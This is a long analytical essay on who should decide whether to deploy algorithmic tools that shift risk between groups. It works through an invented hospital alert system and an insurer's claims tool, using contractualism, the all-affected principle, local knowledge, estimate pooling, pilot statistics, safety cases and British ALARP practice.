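The hospital's software raises the same difficulty. Before anyone separates the results by illness, each patient's risk of dying seems to fall from 4% to 3.55%, so nobody has grounds to object. After an audit identifies the problem, each sickle cell patient can object that her risk has risen to 6%. If the ex ante contractualist considers only known prospects, the hospital can justify its software more easily by never doing the audit. The contractualist could avoid this result by adding a duty to look for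 groups the software may harm.

Judging the outcomes ex post doesn't clearly favour the sickle cell patients either. Four of them die with the software who would have lived without it, but 49 other patients would have the same complaint if the hospital didn't use it. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equally serious objections, which would favour the software unless causing a death by introducing a system is worse than failing to prevent one. If it is worse, the answer depends on whether the hospital already uses the software. If it had used the software for ten years and now planned to switch it off, the 9,800 would be objecting to a new risk.

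James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the wider dilemma that ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, because almost any policy eventually hurts someone badly, while a fully ex ante theory may recommend much the same as cost-benefit analysis. Barbara Fried (2015) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles add up gains and losses under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

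Fried's criticism is a strong objection to giving every exposed person a veto, but a weaker one to the claim that the distribution of a risk matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of 100 people to a 1% chance. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.9 rather than 1. Someone who would still spread the risk thinks that something besides the expected total matters, and she can think this without believing that anyone has a veto.

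### Deciding by affected interests

Consent gives each person a claim against the risks that others impose on her. A different argument would have everyone with something at stake share in the decision, including the people who stand to gain:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally.
2. People usually understand and defend their own interests better than others do.
3. A say in a decision helps people defend the interests it affects.
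4. So everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

This conclusion is called the all-affected principle. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Archon Fung and Sean Gray trace it to the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code, which held that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. They describe modern versions that cover companies and other organisations as well as governments, so the principle could apply to a hospital.

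It is hard to say who counts as affected. If the hospital introduces the software, it affects thousands of patients, but if it rejects the software, their care stays the same. If only people affected by the actual decision could vote, nobody could list the voters until the vote was over. In *Democratically Binding*, Robert Goodin (2011) restates his 2007 proposal to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This means almost everyone, and Goodin accepts that in an ideal world everybody would have a vote on everything.

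Goodin doesn't think that including too many people does much harm. If people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random, and their votes will roughly cancel out. But *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* objects that Goodin's reading, though the only coherent one, makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding who should be in an electorate. For the hospital, the electorate would include anyone who might be admitted one day, so the votes of the 200 sickle cell patients would have little effect on the result.

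*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) proposes instead that votes depend on how much each person has at stake. Suppose each patient gets one vote for every percentage point by which the software would change her risk of dying. The 200 sickle cell patients get two votes each, 400 in all, and the other 9,800 get half a vote each, 4,900 in all. If everyone votes for her own survival, the software wins by about 12 to one, the same as the ratio of deaths it prevents (49) to deaths it causes (four). Weighted voting by self-interested people therefore gives the same result as adding up the deaths. The sickle cell patients have a larger say than they would with equal votes, but they are still outvoted, so weighting protects them no better.

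Some decisions shouldn't be shared with everyone they affect. Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* repeats Nozick's example of a person choosing whom to marry. The rejected suitors may be heartbroken, but they don't get a vote. Job applicants likewise have a lot at stake in an appointment, but it would be absurd to put them on the panel that makes it. Defenders of the principle that everyone affected should have a say usually reply that it applies only within the limits set by other people's rights, such as the right to choose a partner. Valentini answers that even then, many different panels could reasonably make the same appointment, and the principle can't explain why.

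Valentini separates the question of who should decide from how they should decide and what the right decision would be. Being affected by a decision often gives people a claim to have their interests considered, even if it gives them no vote. She notes exceptions, such as a hiring panel, which owes candidates fair treatment but shouldn't choose the one who most needs the salary. An applicant could still reasonably object to the software that screened her, because she can ask for a fair test without asking to decide who gets the job.

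Fung and Gray describe ways to influence a decision without voting on it, such as speaking at a public meeting or having a union negotiate. They also suggest using the principle more modestly, as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision badly affects people who have no influence over it. The sickle cell patients' case would raise that warning. Someone would then have to investigate whether the hospital had treated them unjustly, because their lack of influence doesn't prove that it did.

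Many affected people can't speak for themselves. A patient with a severe infection may be unconscious, and a seven-year-old can't assess the reading tutor her school is buying. Goodin would appoint guardians, who must know the person's interests and be willing to act on them even when their own interests differ. A daughter may know her father's wishes and still prefer the nursing facility that costs her least. Goodin suspects that grandparents would protect children's interests more impartially than parents would. Even a devoted guardian may be a poor substitute for an older child's own judgment. A mother might welcome software that reads her 16-year-old's messages, but some of the privacy the child would lose is privacy from her.

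Affected people who can speak may also disagree with one another. Suppose 150 of the sickle cell patients oppose the hospital's software and 50 support it, some because they have elderly parents whom it would protect. A patients' association could truthfully report that most of its members object, but it couldn't withdraw consent on behalf of the 50. Deciding by majority within the group creates the same problem as deciding by majority in the whole hospital, on a smaller scale. Goodin also thinks the reasons for counting votes limit what a majority may do. If we count votes because everyone's interests matter, a majority can't use the count to justify wanton neglect of someone's life or liberty. Accepting four extra deaths to avoid 49 others is not obviously neglect, but ignoring a cheap way to prevent the four would be.

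### Deciding by local knowledge

Exposed people may deserve a hearing even from a decision-maker who cares only about getting the facts right:

1. How much harm a system does depends partly on the place where people use it.
2. The people there know relevant facts that outside experts don't.
3. Decision-makers who lack those facts will make avoidable mistakes.
4. So decision-makers should use what those people know.

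The classic example comes from sheep farms in Cumbria, in north-west England, which the sociologist Brian Wynne described in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the Cumbrian hills. Government scientists expected contamination in the sheep to fall quickly, so officials at first restricted sheep sales for only three weeks. The scientists had relied on evidence from clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants absorb little of it. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating it. The last restrictions in Cumbria ended in 2012.

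The farmers also saw problems in the scientists' attempts to help. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce the contamination, scientists fenced sheep into treated plots. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists could not have learned this by measuring caesium, and they later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason the farmers had given.

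The farmers' knowledge had limits too. Many suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which officials at first denied. Scientists later concluded that about half of the caesium predated Chernobyl and came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. The farmers had good reason for suspicion, but confirming where the caesium came from took laboratory measurements.

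Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a narrower conclusion from the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argued that the Cumbrian farmers deserved a place in the technical discussion because they were experts on hill sheep, even though they had no formal qualifications. People who only lived nearby or ate lamb had no such expertise. Collins and Evans accepted that the wider public should take part in the political side of a decision, but they argued that being affected by a technical question doesn't make someone good at answering it.

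Wynne replied in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans had taken the question for granted, when public disputes are often about which question to ask. Both points apply in the hospital. Sickle cell patients can't estimate the software's effect on 10,000 people, but a patient who has had the disease for 30 years may be able to tell an ordinary attack of pain from an infection before any blood test can. She may also ask why the hospital chose software that depends on blood tests.

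An affected person's knowledge is useful only if somebody believes her. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who she is. Patients with sickle cell disease often report that staff suspect them of exaggerating their pain to get opioids, and in the United States most of these patients are Black. If a nurse dismisses such a patient's warning because of a racial stereotype, he treats her unjustly and loses information that could save her life.

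On Fricker's account, a listener can have good reasons to doubt a complaint, and an honest mistake about someone's reliability isn't testimonial injustice. If the nurse ignores the patient only because the software gives the patient a low score, the problem may be too much faith in the software rather than prejudice. But prejudice could still have affected the records used to train the software. If staff had been slow to believe such patients for years, the hospital's records would show their infections starting hours later than they did, and the software would learn the wrong times.

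This argument gives exposed people a strong claim to supply evidence and question the experts' assumptions. Their claim to make the final decision is much weaker, because they can know something the experts missed without knowing everything else the decision depends on.

### Deciding by accountability

Managers often defend their authority by pointing out that they will take the blame if something goes wrong. Their argument is roughly this:

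1. Somebody must answer for a decision's results by explaining them, compensating people for harm and accepting penalties.
2. It is unfair to make someone answer for a decision that other people made.
3. People decide more carefully when they will have to answer for the results.
4. So whoever will answer for the results should decide.

The argument raises a problem for anyone who would give the sickle cell patients a veto. If they block the software, 49 other patients whom it would have saved will die each year, and the patients' association will not have to explain this to the families of those who died. The hospital at least answers to a board and a regulator, and has a legal department that families can contact.

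But the third premise holds only if the decision-maker answers for most of the harm. The insurer bore only a tenth of its patients' losses, and a hospital may never answer for an infection that everyone attributes to the patient's illness. Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame a human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. When a sickle cell patient dies, investigators might blame the nurse who ignored the alarm, although managers bought the software that had led her to ignore it. That blame seems a poor reason to say the nurse should have chosen the software.

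The argument also leaves open who should be accountable. The law could hold the hospital's managers, the software's supplier or a public agency accountable for the software, and whichever one it chose would then have a claim to decide. The second premise shows only that the power to decide and accountability should go together, so a society could just as well choose the decision-maker first and then hold that party accountable.

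*Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) defines an ethical risk as any risk that may cause someone involved with an AI system to fail in a responsibility to others. People who depend on a decision-maker's choices are at ethical risk if her failure could wrong or harm them. On this account, the managers have responsibilities to the sickle cell patients whether or not any patient would win a lawsuit.

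### Dividing the decision into questions

Suppose an engineer now finds a way to switch the software off for the sickle cell patients. Nurses would go back to checking them the old way, which would cost an extra $400,000 a year. Total deaths would fall from 355 to 351, because the software would still save the 49 patients and no longer harm the four.

All five arguments favour the exemption. It costs $100,000 for each death it prevents, and American regulators have commonly been willing to spend around $10 million per death prevented, so even an expert who cares only about totals should recommend it. It removes the sickle cell patients' objection to the added risk, and no other patient loses the software's protection. Patients who know why the alarms fail could have suggested it, and managers who ignored such a cheap remedy would struggle to defend themselves afterwards.

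The exemption also shows why no one person's judgment settles everything. Buying the software requires answers to several questions, and different people are well placed to answer them.

| Question | Who should lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients in each group die with and without the software? | Statisticians independent of the supplier | They can compare thousands of cases |
| Why does it fail, and what do the records miss? | Patients and ward nurses, working with the statisticians | They see the failures happen |
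| What else could the hospital do? | Engineers, managers and patients together | Each may know of an option the others have missed |
| May the hospital raise one group's risk to lower everyone else's? | A body that must give reasons to both groups | Each group has a claim, and neither should judge its own case |
| Who makes the final choice? | A named person or board with the power to stop the software | Somebody has to answer for the result |

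Valentini's argument supports this approach, since she thinks the right decision-maker depends on an activity's purpose and circumstances. Hansson similarly thinks the role of experts is to investigate facts and options rather than to decide. Sunstein could also accept much of this approach, because his demand that officials correct factual mistakes doesn't require statisticians to settle questions of fairness.

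If the exemption is impossible, the arguments no longer agree on what to do. Adding up the deaths favours the software, and so does a vote weighted by what each patient has at stake. Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk counts against it, unless the hospital can offer the 200 patients something new that leaves them better off overall. The arguments from local knowledge and accountability don't settle the matter. Reasonable people could disagree here, so whoever decides should tell the sickle cell patients that the hospital is asking them to bear a higher risk for the benefit of others. The statement "the data show the software is safe" would be false for these patients, and it would present a moral choice as a factual finding.

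The questions overlap. If the statisticians count only deaths, they have assumed that a night of untreated pain doesn't matter, which is a value judgment. Patients should therefore help choose what the statisticians count. Neither the patients nor the managers should be able to change the count afterwards because they dislike the result.

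## Combining the two judgments in a deployment decision

A deployer that accepts this division of questions still needs a procedure for deciding. It can separate the questions that evidence can settle from those it can't, combine or test the two sides' estimates of harm, and then apply a rule that everyone has seen in advance.

The invented insurer's tool saves $40 a case. Each time it ends a patient's care too early, it causes a $10,000 loss, of which the patient bears $9,000. Counting both sides' losses, the tool is worth using only if it causes harm in fewer than 0.4% of cases. Counting only the insurer's losses, that threshold rises to 4%. Suppose the insurer expects harm in 0.2% of cases and the patients expect it in 2%. Both estimates are below 4%, so the disagreement affects the decision only if someone counts the patients' losses.

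### Separating facts from values

How often the tool ends care too early, how large the patients' bills are, and how long they take to recover are questions of fact, whoever answers them. But patients can judge better than the insurer how bad it is to come home unable to climb the stairs, and no measurement can establish whether a saving justifies that harm.

*Understanding Risk* offers the best-known model for handling both kinds of question. A committee of the US National Research Council wrote it in 1996 to advise federal agencies, which usually had scientists assess a risk and then summarise the results for officials. The committee objected that even an excellent summary is no use if the scientists have studied the wrong question. For example, the government had spent billions of dollars studying possible leaks from a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but many opponents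 wanted to know other things, such as why a state without nuclear power plants should take the waste.

The committee's alternative goes back and forth between analysis and deliberation. Analysis uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation is discussion among officials, experts and the people affected about what to study, what the results mean and what to do. Patients, nurses and managers discussing the insurer's tool might first agree to count falls at home and relatives' unpaid care as well as bills. Analysts would then measure these. If most of the measured harm fell on patients who live alone, the group could ask for a closer study of those patients before discussing whether to go ahead with the tool.

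This process can produce a decision before all the facts are known. In 1992 and 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency and the parties concerned negotiated limits on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water, but found that they knew too little about the untreated water in different regions. So they proposed provisional limits and a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing data, and agreed to reconsider the limits in a few years. A deployer could approve a tool on similar terms.

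The committee also said that analysis cannot determine whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15% risk for each of two people, even though the expected number of cancers is the same.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a stricter separation for AI. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which the system must meet it. Engineers then test whether the system's failure rate is below that limit. Levy and Perl compare the limit to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in exchange for mobility. Setting it first stops a deployer from seeing the results and then deciding that they are good enough. However, their proposed test measures how often small changes to a system's input turn a correct answer into a wrong one, while the insurer needs to know how often patients lose care they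 still need. The resulting certificate also doesn't cover fairness, and Levy and Perl leave open how the authority should choose the limit.

A strict sequence can also commit the analysis to the wrong question, because values affect the analysis from the start. In Chester, Pennsylvania, state officials planned to assess the health risk that one proposed soil-treatment plant would add. Residents pointed out that their city already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator, and a federal office agreed to study the combined pollution instead, as the National Academies committee describes. A call-centre agent could make the same complaint if her employer assessed five monitoring tools separately and found each one tolerable. The deployer should therefore let affected people help define a failure, then set the acceptable failure rate before testing.

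Deliberation takes time, but *Public Participation*, a 2008 review by the National Academies, found that it improves decisions on average, though it sometimes makes them worse. Few of the studies it reviewed were experiments, and researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it. In one experiment, people who discussed a tree-planting scheme in small groups considered more issues than people who only answered a survey, but the average amount they would pay for it didn't change. Similarly, discussing a tool with patients may not make them accept it, but the deployer may learn what they object to.

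### Combining two estimates

If nobody can test the tool yet, the deployer has to combine the insurer's estimate of 0.2% with the patients' estimate of 2%. The simplest option is to average them, which gives 1.1%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 499 for the insurer and 1 to 49 for the patients. The square root of 499 × 49 is about 156, so the combined odds are about 1 to 156, or about 0.6%.

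Both results are above 0.4%, so both methods lead to rejecting the tool. They would lead to different decisions if the tool saved $100 a case, because the threshold would then be 1%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right method depends on where the numbers came from, and that using the wrong one can lead to substantial losses even when several methods often produce the same decision.

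Averaging the two estimates is right when one of them is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose the tool gains a net $20 a case if harm occurs in 0.2% of cases, and loses $160 a case if harm occurs in 2%. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected loss is $70 a case, the same as at their average of 1.1%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends averaging on these grounds and adds that a single unreliable source can't move an average of many estimates very far.

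The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to very low estimates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that this method, also called logarithmic pooling, typically does better than averaging on real forecasts. It is exactly right if both sides have independent evidence and overstate it in a particular way, for example by reporting odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1. It is more defensible for two experienced forecasters than for two parties with money at stake, who can exploit it. If the insurer claimed a harm rate of one in a million, the geometric method would give 0.014% and approve the tool, while the average would still be 1%. Averaging is instead vulnerable to high estimates, since patients could block the tool by naming any figure above 0.8%, whatever the insurer said.

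If both sides will share the evidence behind their estimates, combining that evidence is better than combining the estimates. Suppose the insurer found four harms in 2,000 cases and a patients' association found ten in 500. Together they found 14 in 2,500, or 0.56%. As Tammet and colleagues note, samples should be added together only if they don't overlap. The association's 500 cases must also be typical, which they won't be if patients contacted it because something had gone wrong.

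The deployer could also give more weight to whoever has been more accurate before. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes such weights as a measure of each expert's quality. The insurer's estimate would need 89% of the weight to bring the average down to 0.4%, or 70% with the geometric method. To justify that much weight, the insurer would need a good record of predicting early discharges. A good record of predicting costs wouldn't be enough, because that is a different skill. Patients have usually had no chance to build a record, so treating the lack of one as a bad record would exclude them.

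### Testing instead of averaging

The insurer's and the patients' estimates differ by a factor of ten, so even a modest pilot should show whose estimate is closer. In 1,000 cases, the insurer expects two harms and the patients expect 20. If harms occur independently and at a steady rate, the number of harms follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly *k* harms when *λ* are expected is e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!.

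The probability of three harms is about 18% if the insurer is right and about 0.0003% if the patients are, so this result favours the insurer's estimate by about 66,000 to 1. Each additional harm divides that ratio by ten.

| Harms in 1,000 cases | Estimate favoured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Insurer's 0.2% | 66,000 to 1 |
| 7 | Insurer's 0.2% | 7 to 1 |
| 8 | Patients' 2% | 1.5 to 1 |
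| 12 | Patients' 2% | 15,000 to 1 |

Evidence this strong can outweigh a lot of prior suspicion. Someone who initially thought the patients' estimate was 100 times as likely to be right as the insurer's should still favour the insurer's by about 660 to 1 after a pilot with three harms. Averaging the two estimates would instead give 1.1% however many patients were harmed in the pilot.

But both sides could be wrong. Three harms in 1,000 cases suggest a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. That rules out the patients' estimate of 2%, but it doesn't show that the rate is below the 0.4% threshold. Twelve harms would be more decisive, because the whole interval, from about 0.6% to 2.1%, would be above the threshold.

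After three harms, patients cannot show that the tool is too dangerous and the insurer cannot show that it is safe enough, so the decision goes against whichever side has the burden of proof. The National Academies committee warned that standard statistical tests favour whoever wants to go ahead, because they treat an activity as safe until someone proves otherwise.

Putting the burden of proof on the insurer would require a larger pilot. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.4%, a 1,000-case pilot would have to produce no harms at all. Even if the true rate is 0.2%, as the insurer claims, that would happen only 14% of the time. With 5,000 cases, the tool could pass with up to 12 harms, and at a true rate of 0.2% it would pass about 79% of the time.

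Several things can break these calculations:

- **Missing reports.** Suppose only one harm in four reaches the people running the pilot. The insurer should then expect half a report and the patients five. Three reports would favour the patients by 11 to 1, when the same number had seemed to favour the insurer by 66,000 to 1. The pilot's staff need to contact every patient rather than wait for complaints.
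- **Harms that would have happened anyway.** If staff working without the tool end care too early in five cases per 1,000, the two sides should expect seven and 25 harms in the pilot. Eight harms would then favour the insurer by about 2,500 to 1. A comparison group would reveal how many mistakes staff make without the tool.
- **Rare disasters.** A harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 cases. If it costs $1 million, it adds an average of $100 a case, more than twice what the tool saves.

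A pilot can also measure the wrong thing. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that after Medicare's WISeR pilot began, use of the targeted services fell, while use of other services did not change significantly. That contrast suggests the pilot caused the drop, but a count of procedures can't show how many patients went without care they needed.

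WISeR is also mandatory. A pilot that patients can't refuse exposes them to the risk in dispute, and any who turn out to be right about that risk will have been harmed. The insurer could ask for volunteers, though they may be healthier than other patients. It could also start by running the tool without showing staff its projections, and compare those projections with what happens to patients. This would expose patients to no new risk from the tool, but the insurer wouldn't learn how staff behave when they can see a projection.

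If the insurer does run a live pilot, it can limit the harm by agreeing to stop at the eighth case. If the patients are right, the pilot would stop after about 400 cases on average. If the insurer is right, the chance that the pilot would stop early by mistake is only about one in 900. Medicare's letters show why such a rule should be in writing. Hanson reports that within three months of WISeR's launch, the agency had challenged four of the six contractors over problems such as backlogs and patterns of denials. Without a rule, the two sides can argue indefinitely about whether such problems are bad enough to suspend a pilot.

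People also need to believe that a bad result would end the project. Test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, were meant to reduce uncertainty about its risks but increased the controversy. Some neighbours feared that by the end of the tests, so much money would have gone into the incinerator that the government couldn't refuse it. Patients would have the same reason to distrust an insurer that dismissed half its reviewers before the pilot started.

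### Choosing a decision rule

Even if testing establishes the harm rate, the two sides must still decide whether it is acceptable, and reasonable rules give different answers. At a harm rate of 0.3%, the insurer gains $37 a case and patients lose $27, for a net gain of $10. At 0.5%, the insurer gains $35 and patients lose $45, for a net loss of $10.

| Rule | Tool with a 0.3% harm rate | Tool with a 0.5% harm rate |
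|---|---|---|
| The insurer considers only itself | Approve | Approve |
| Total gains must exceed total losses | Approve | Reject |
| The same, but patients' losses count double | Reject | Reject |
| No group's risk may exceed 1% | Approve if the risk is evenly spread | Approve if the risk is evenly spread |
| The insurer must fully compensate patients | Approve | Reject |
| Patients have a veto and receive no payment | Reject | Reject |
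| Patients have a veto and the insurer may pay them | Approve | Reject |

Adding up gains and losses is the simplest rule, but it treats a dollar as worth the same to insurers and families. Giving patients' losses extra weight corrects for this. If their losses count double, the threshold falls to 0.21%. At a harm rate of 0.3%, any weight above about 1.4 is enough to reject the tool. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the weight before they knew the harm rate, because otherwise each could choose the weight that gave the answer it wanted.

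A cap on each group's risk protects groups whose high risk an average would hide. Suppose a tenth of patients live alone and face a 2.1% risk, while the rest face 0.1%. The overall risk is 0.3%, but a 1% cap would reject the tool. But the same cap would approve a tool that harmed 0.5% of every group, even if the tool did more harm than good. A cap therefore works better alongside a comparison of total harm and benefit than in place of one.

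Compensation and a veto with payment both change who ends up with the gains. At 0.3%, the insurer could pay patients between $27 and $37 a case and leave both sides better off. Even the rule that counts patients' losses double would then approve the tool. At 0.5%, no payment would leave both sides better off. A veto is therefore less obstructive than it sounds if the parties can bargain. But thousands of patients can't each negotiate with an insurer, so someone would have to do it for them.

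A flat payment also wouldn't fix an uneven risk. Patients who live alone would lose an average of $189 a case, so a payment of $30 would still leave them $159 worse off. The insurer would do better to exempt them from the tool. Money is a poor substitute for some things patients might lose, such as the ability to walk.

For this tool, an insurer could defend approval at 0.3% if it compensated patients and no group faced a much higher risk. At 0.5%, the tool passes only under a cap used alone or a rule based on the insurer's self-interest, and neither rule depends on whether the tool does more good than harm.

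### Asking people about specific trade-offs

Affected people should have a say in the numbers chosen for the cap and the extra weight. General surveys about AI help little with this, but some researchers now ask people to weigh the risks and benefits of a particular use. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, had 488 Germans read a story about a landlord and a tenant who each get legal advice from AI. The two can't agree and go to court, where another AI tool settles the dispute without a human judge.

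Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The averages were almost identical, at 3.29 for the advice tool and 3.28 for the settlement tool. Yet according to Kieslich and colleagues, the EU's AI Act treats the settlement tool as high-risk and the advice tool as limited-risk.

Their reasons were more useful than their scores, because a court can't tell from an average score of 3.28 what it should change. For both uses, people worried most about errors. The lack of a human element came second for the settlement tool but third for the advice tool, behind gaps in the AI's knowledge. Some said they would accept the technology if lawyers supervised it, which is a condition a court could act on.

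The study didn't measure what error rate people would accept, so it can't be used to set a threshold. Most participants were probably not in a dispute with a landlord at the time. An insurer could improve on it by asking recent patients to choose between realistic options, such as a faster decision with a 0.3% risk of losing care too early and a slower one with a 0.1% risk. The Australian study of breast screening used choices like these.

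Even this approach won't capture everyone's view, because some people don't weigh risks against benefits but follow a rule, such as that only a person should judge another person. A lower error rate won't satisfy someone who holds such a rule, but the option to have a person decide might. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) recommends doing more research on rule-based reasoning about AI and involving a wide range of people in judging its uses, particularly in workplaces.

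### Counting the cost of not deploying

In the German study, people who thought the country's courts were unfair were no more willing to accept AI in legal disputes than people who trusted the courts. They may have judged the AI on its own instead of comparing it with the existing courts. Deployers and affected people both need to compare a tool with what it would replace, because rejecting the tool means keeping what is already there.

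Delay also has a cost. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 cases a year and testing takes six months. If the insurer is right about the 0.2%, waiting gives up $20 a case, or $1 million in total. If the patients are right about the 2%, waiting avoids a loss of $160 a case, or $8 million. Waiting is worthwhile if there is more than about an 11% chance that the patients are right. A strong pilot result would make that chance far lower, and further testing could then cost more than it saved.

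The infection software in the earlier example would prevent a net 45 deaths a year, so if the hospital delayed using it for six months, about 22 more patients would die. The hospital could prevent some of those deaths by starting with patients for whom it has good evidence that the software works, while testing the software silently on the others.

Patients may also lose the most from a refusal to deploy the tool. The harm rates in the insurer's case cover only the harm the tool adds. If tired reviewers working by hand ended care too early more often than the tool did, the tool would reduce that harm, and patients would have a reason to demand it even if the insurer saved no money.

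## What affected people's judgments can do in a safety case

Once a deployer has chosen a decision rule, it still has to convince other people that its tool meets that rule. Operators in nuclear power, railways and several other industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after a reactor fire at Windscale. Other British industries followed after their own disasters. The latest was high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

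Under this approach the regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met that goal. This suits technologies that change faster than detailed rules can, but it means the organisation with the most to gain from approval writes the argument.

### How the argument fits together

A safety case starts with a top claim and breaks it into sub-claims until each one can be supported directly with evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, so the case has to specify the pump and define "routine use" and "adequately safe". It then has a sub-claim for each known hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. It also includes assumptions, such as that patients will use the pump as the user's guide describes.

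A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, which the authors must answer or concede. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false. In Hawkins's example, experience with earlier pumps shows that the materials can cause allergic reactions, so the authors' list of hazards is incomplete. Others give reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the pumps that leave the factory differ from the design document, an analysis of the design proves little about them, though they may still be safe.

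Hawkins describes five ways to respond to a defeater. The people writing the safety case can show that the defeater is wrong, change the system or the argument, give better reasons to trust their evidence, show that operators will use the system as the argument assumes, or monitor the system for signs of trouble. He wants them to look for defeaters each time they add a layer of claims, instead of leaving the search to a reviewer at the end.

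### A safety case for the claims tool

Suppose the invented insurer has tried its claims tool on 5,000 cases and found 12 harms, the most that the pilot's rules allowed. Its safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | What the insurer writes | Where patients' judgment could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The tool is acceptably safe for helping staff decide when cover for nursing care should end | Whether staff really use it that way |
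| List of harms | Medical bills and slower recovery when care ends too early | Harms the insurer left out, such as falls at home |
| Severity | $10,000 per harm | How bad it is to come home unable to climb the stairs |
| Meaning of "acceptably safe" | Harm in fewer than 0.4% of all cases and no more than 1% in any group | Whether those limits are fair to people who get none of the saving |
| Sub-claim: care rarely ends too early | Evidence: 12 harms in 5,000 cases | Harms the pilot missed |
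| Sub-claim: no group's risk exceeds the limit | Evidence: harm rates by age and diagnosis | Groups the insurer did not check |
| Sub-claim: staff overrule the tool when it is wrong | Evidence: a written policy and training records | What staff have told families |
| Assumption | Follow-up calls found every harm | Who never got a call |

The last column becomes useful when patients turn their doubts into defeaters. Suppose a patients' association learns that the follow-up calls never reached 400 of the 5,000 patients, including some who were back in hospital. One more harm would bring the total to 13, and the tool would fail. The insurer therefore has to trace the 400 before it can rely on the pilot, even though the missed calls don't prove that care ended too early for any of them.

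Suppose it does, and finds no further harms. The association then objects that the tool seems to be built on the assumption that somebody will be at home to help. The insurer checks and finds that nine of the 12 harms happened to the 500 patients who live alone. Their rate is 1.8%, above the 1% limit, so the sub-claim about groups is false as it stands. The insurer therefore exempts patients who live alone from the tool. If they account for 10,000 of its 100,000 cases a year, it gives up $400,000 in savings and prevents about 180 harms, valued at $1.8 million.

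A daughter might report that a care coordinator was afraid to depart from the tool's date. One remark is weak evidence, but the insurer can't refute it by citing the written policy, which only shows what managers told staff to do. The insurer could check how often staff overrule the tool and what happens to those who do. Another family might suspect that the tool cuts off patients who complain. If the tool has no access to complaints, the insurer can rebut this by letting an independent reviewer inspect the tool's inputs.

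Evidence can't settle an objection to the 0.4% limit itself. The insurer can at least record who chose the limit, what they were told and who disagreed, so that readers don't mistake the limit for a measured result.

Patients play this part in the invented insurer's case, but companies, specialists and regulators do most of the work in the established systems for judging safety cases.

### How British regulators decide what is acceptable

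British law generally requires employers to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, have to decide whether a company has done so, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains. The company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure that costs a little more than it is worth is still compulsory. According to Bampton (2025), HSE doesn't define "gross" but suggests looking at what others have done in comparable circumstances.

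Some risks are too high to tolerate in almost any circumstances. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, traces this idea to a 1992 document on nuclear power that divided risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests an upper limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public. Below about one in a million per year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company may run the risk if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

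An American insurer has no such duty towards its patients, but applying the rule would change its decision. With the exemption in place, the pilot's remaining three harms in 4,500 cases imply about 60 a year among 90,000 patients. Suppose a nurse could phone each of those patients before cover ends, at $8 a call, and prevent 48 of the 60 harms. The calls would cost $720,000 and prevent losses of $480,000. The insurer would reject the calls if it simply compared these totals, but under ALARP it would probably have to make them, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

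Patients' judgment of severity could also change the answer. If families showed that relatives' lost wages and unpaid care bring the true loss to $20,000 per harm, the calls would prevent $960,000 of losses and would be justified even on the simple comparison.

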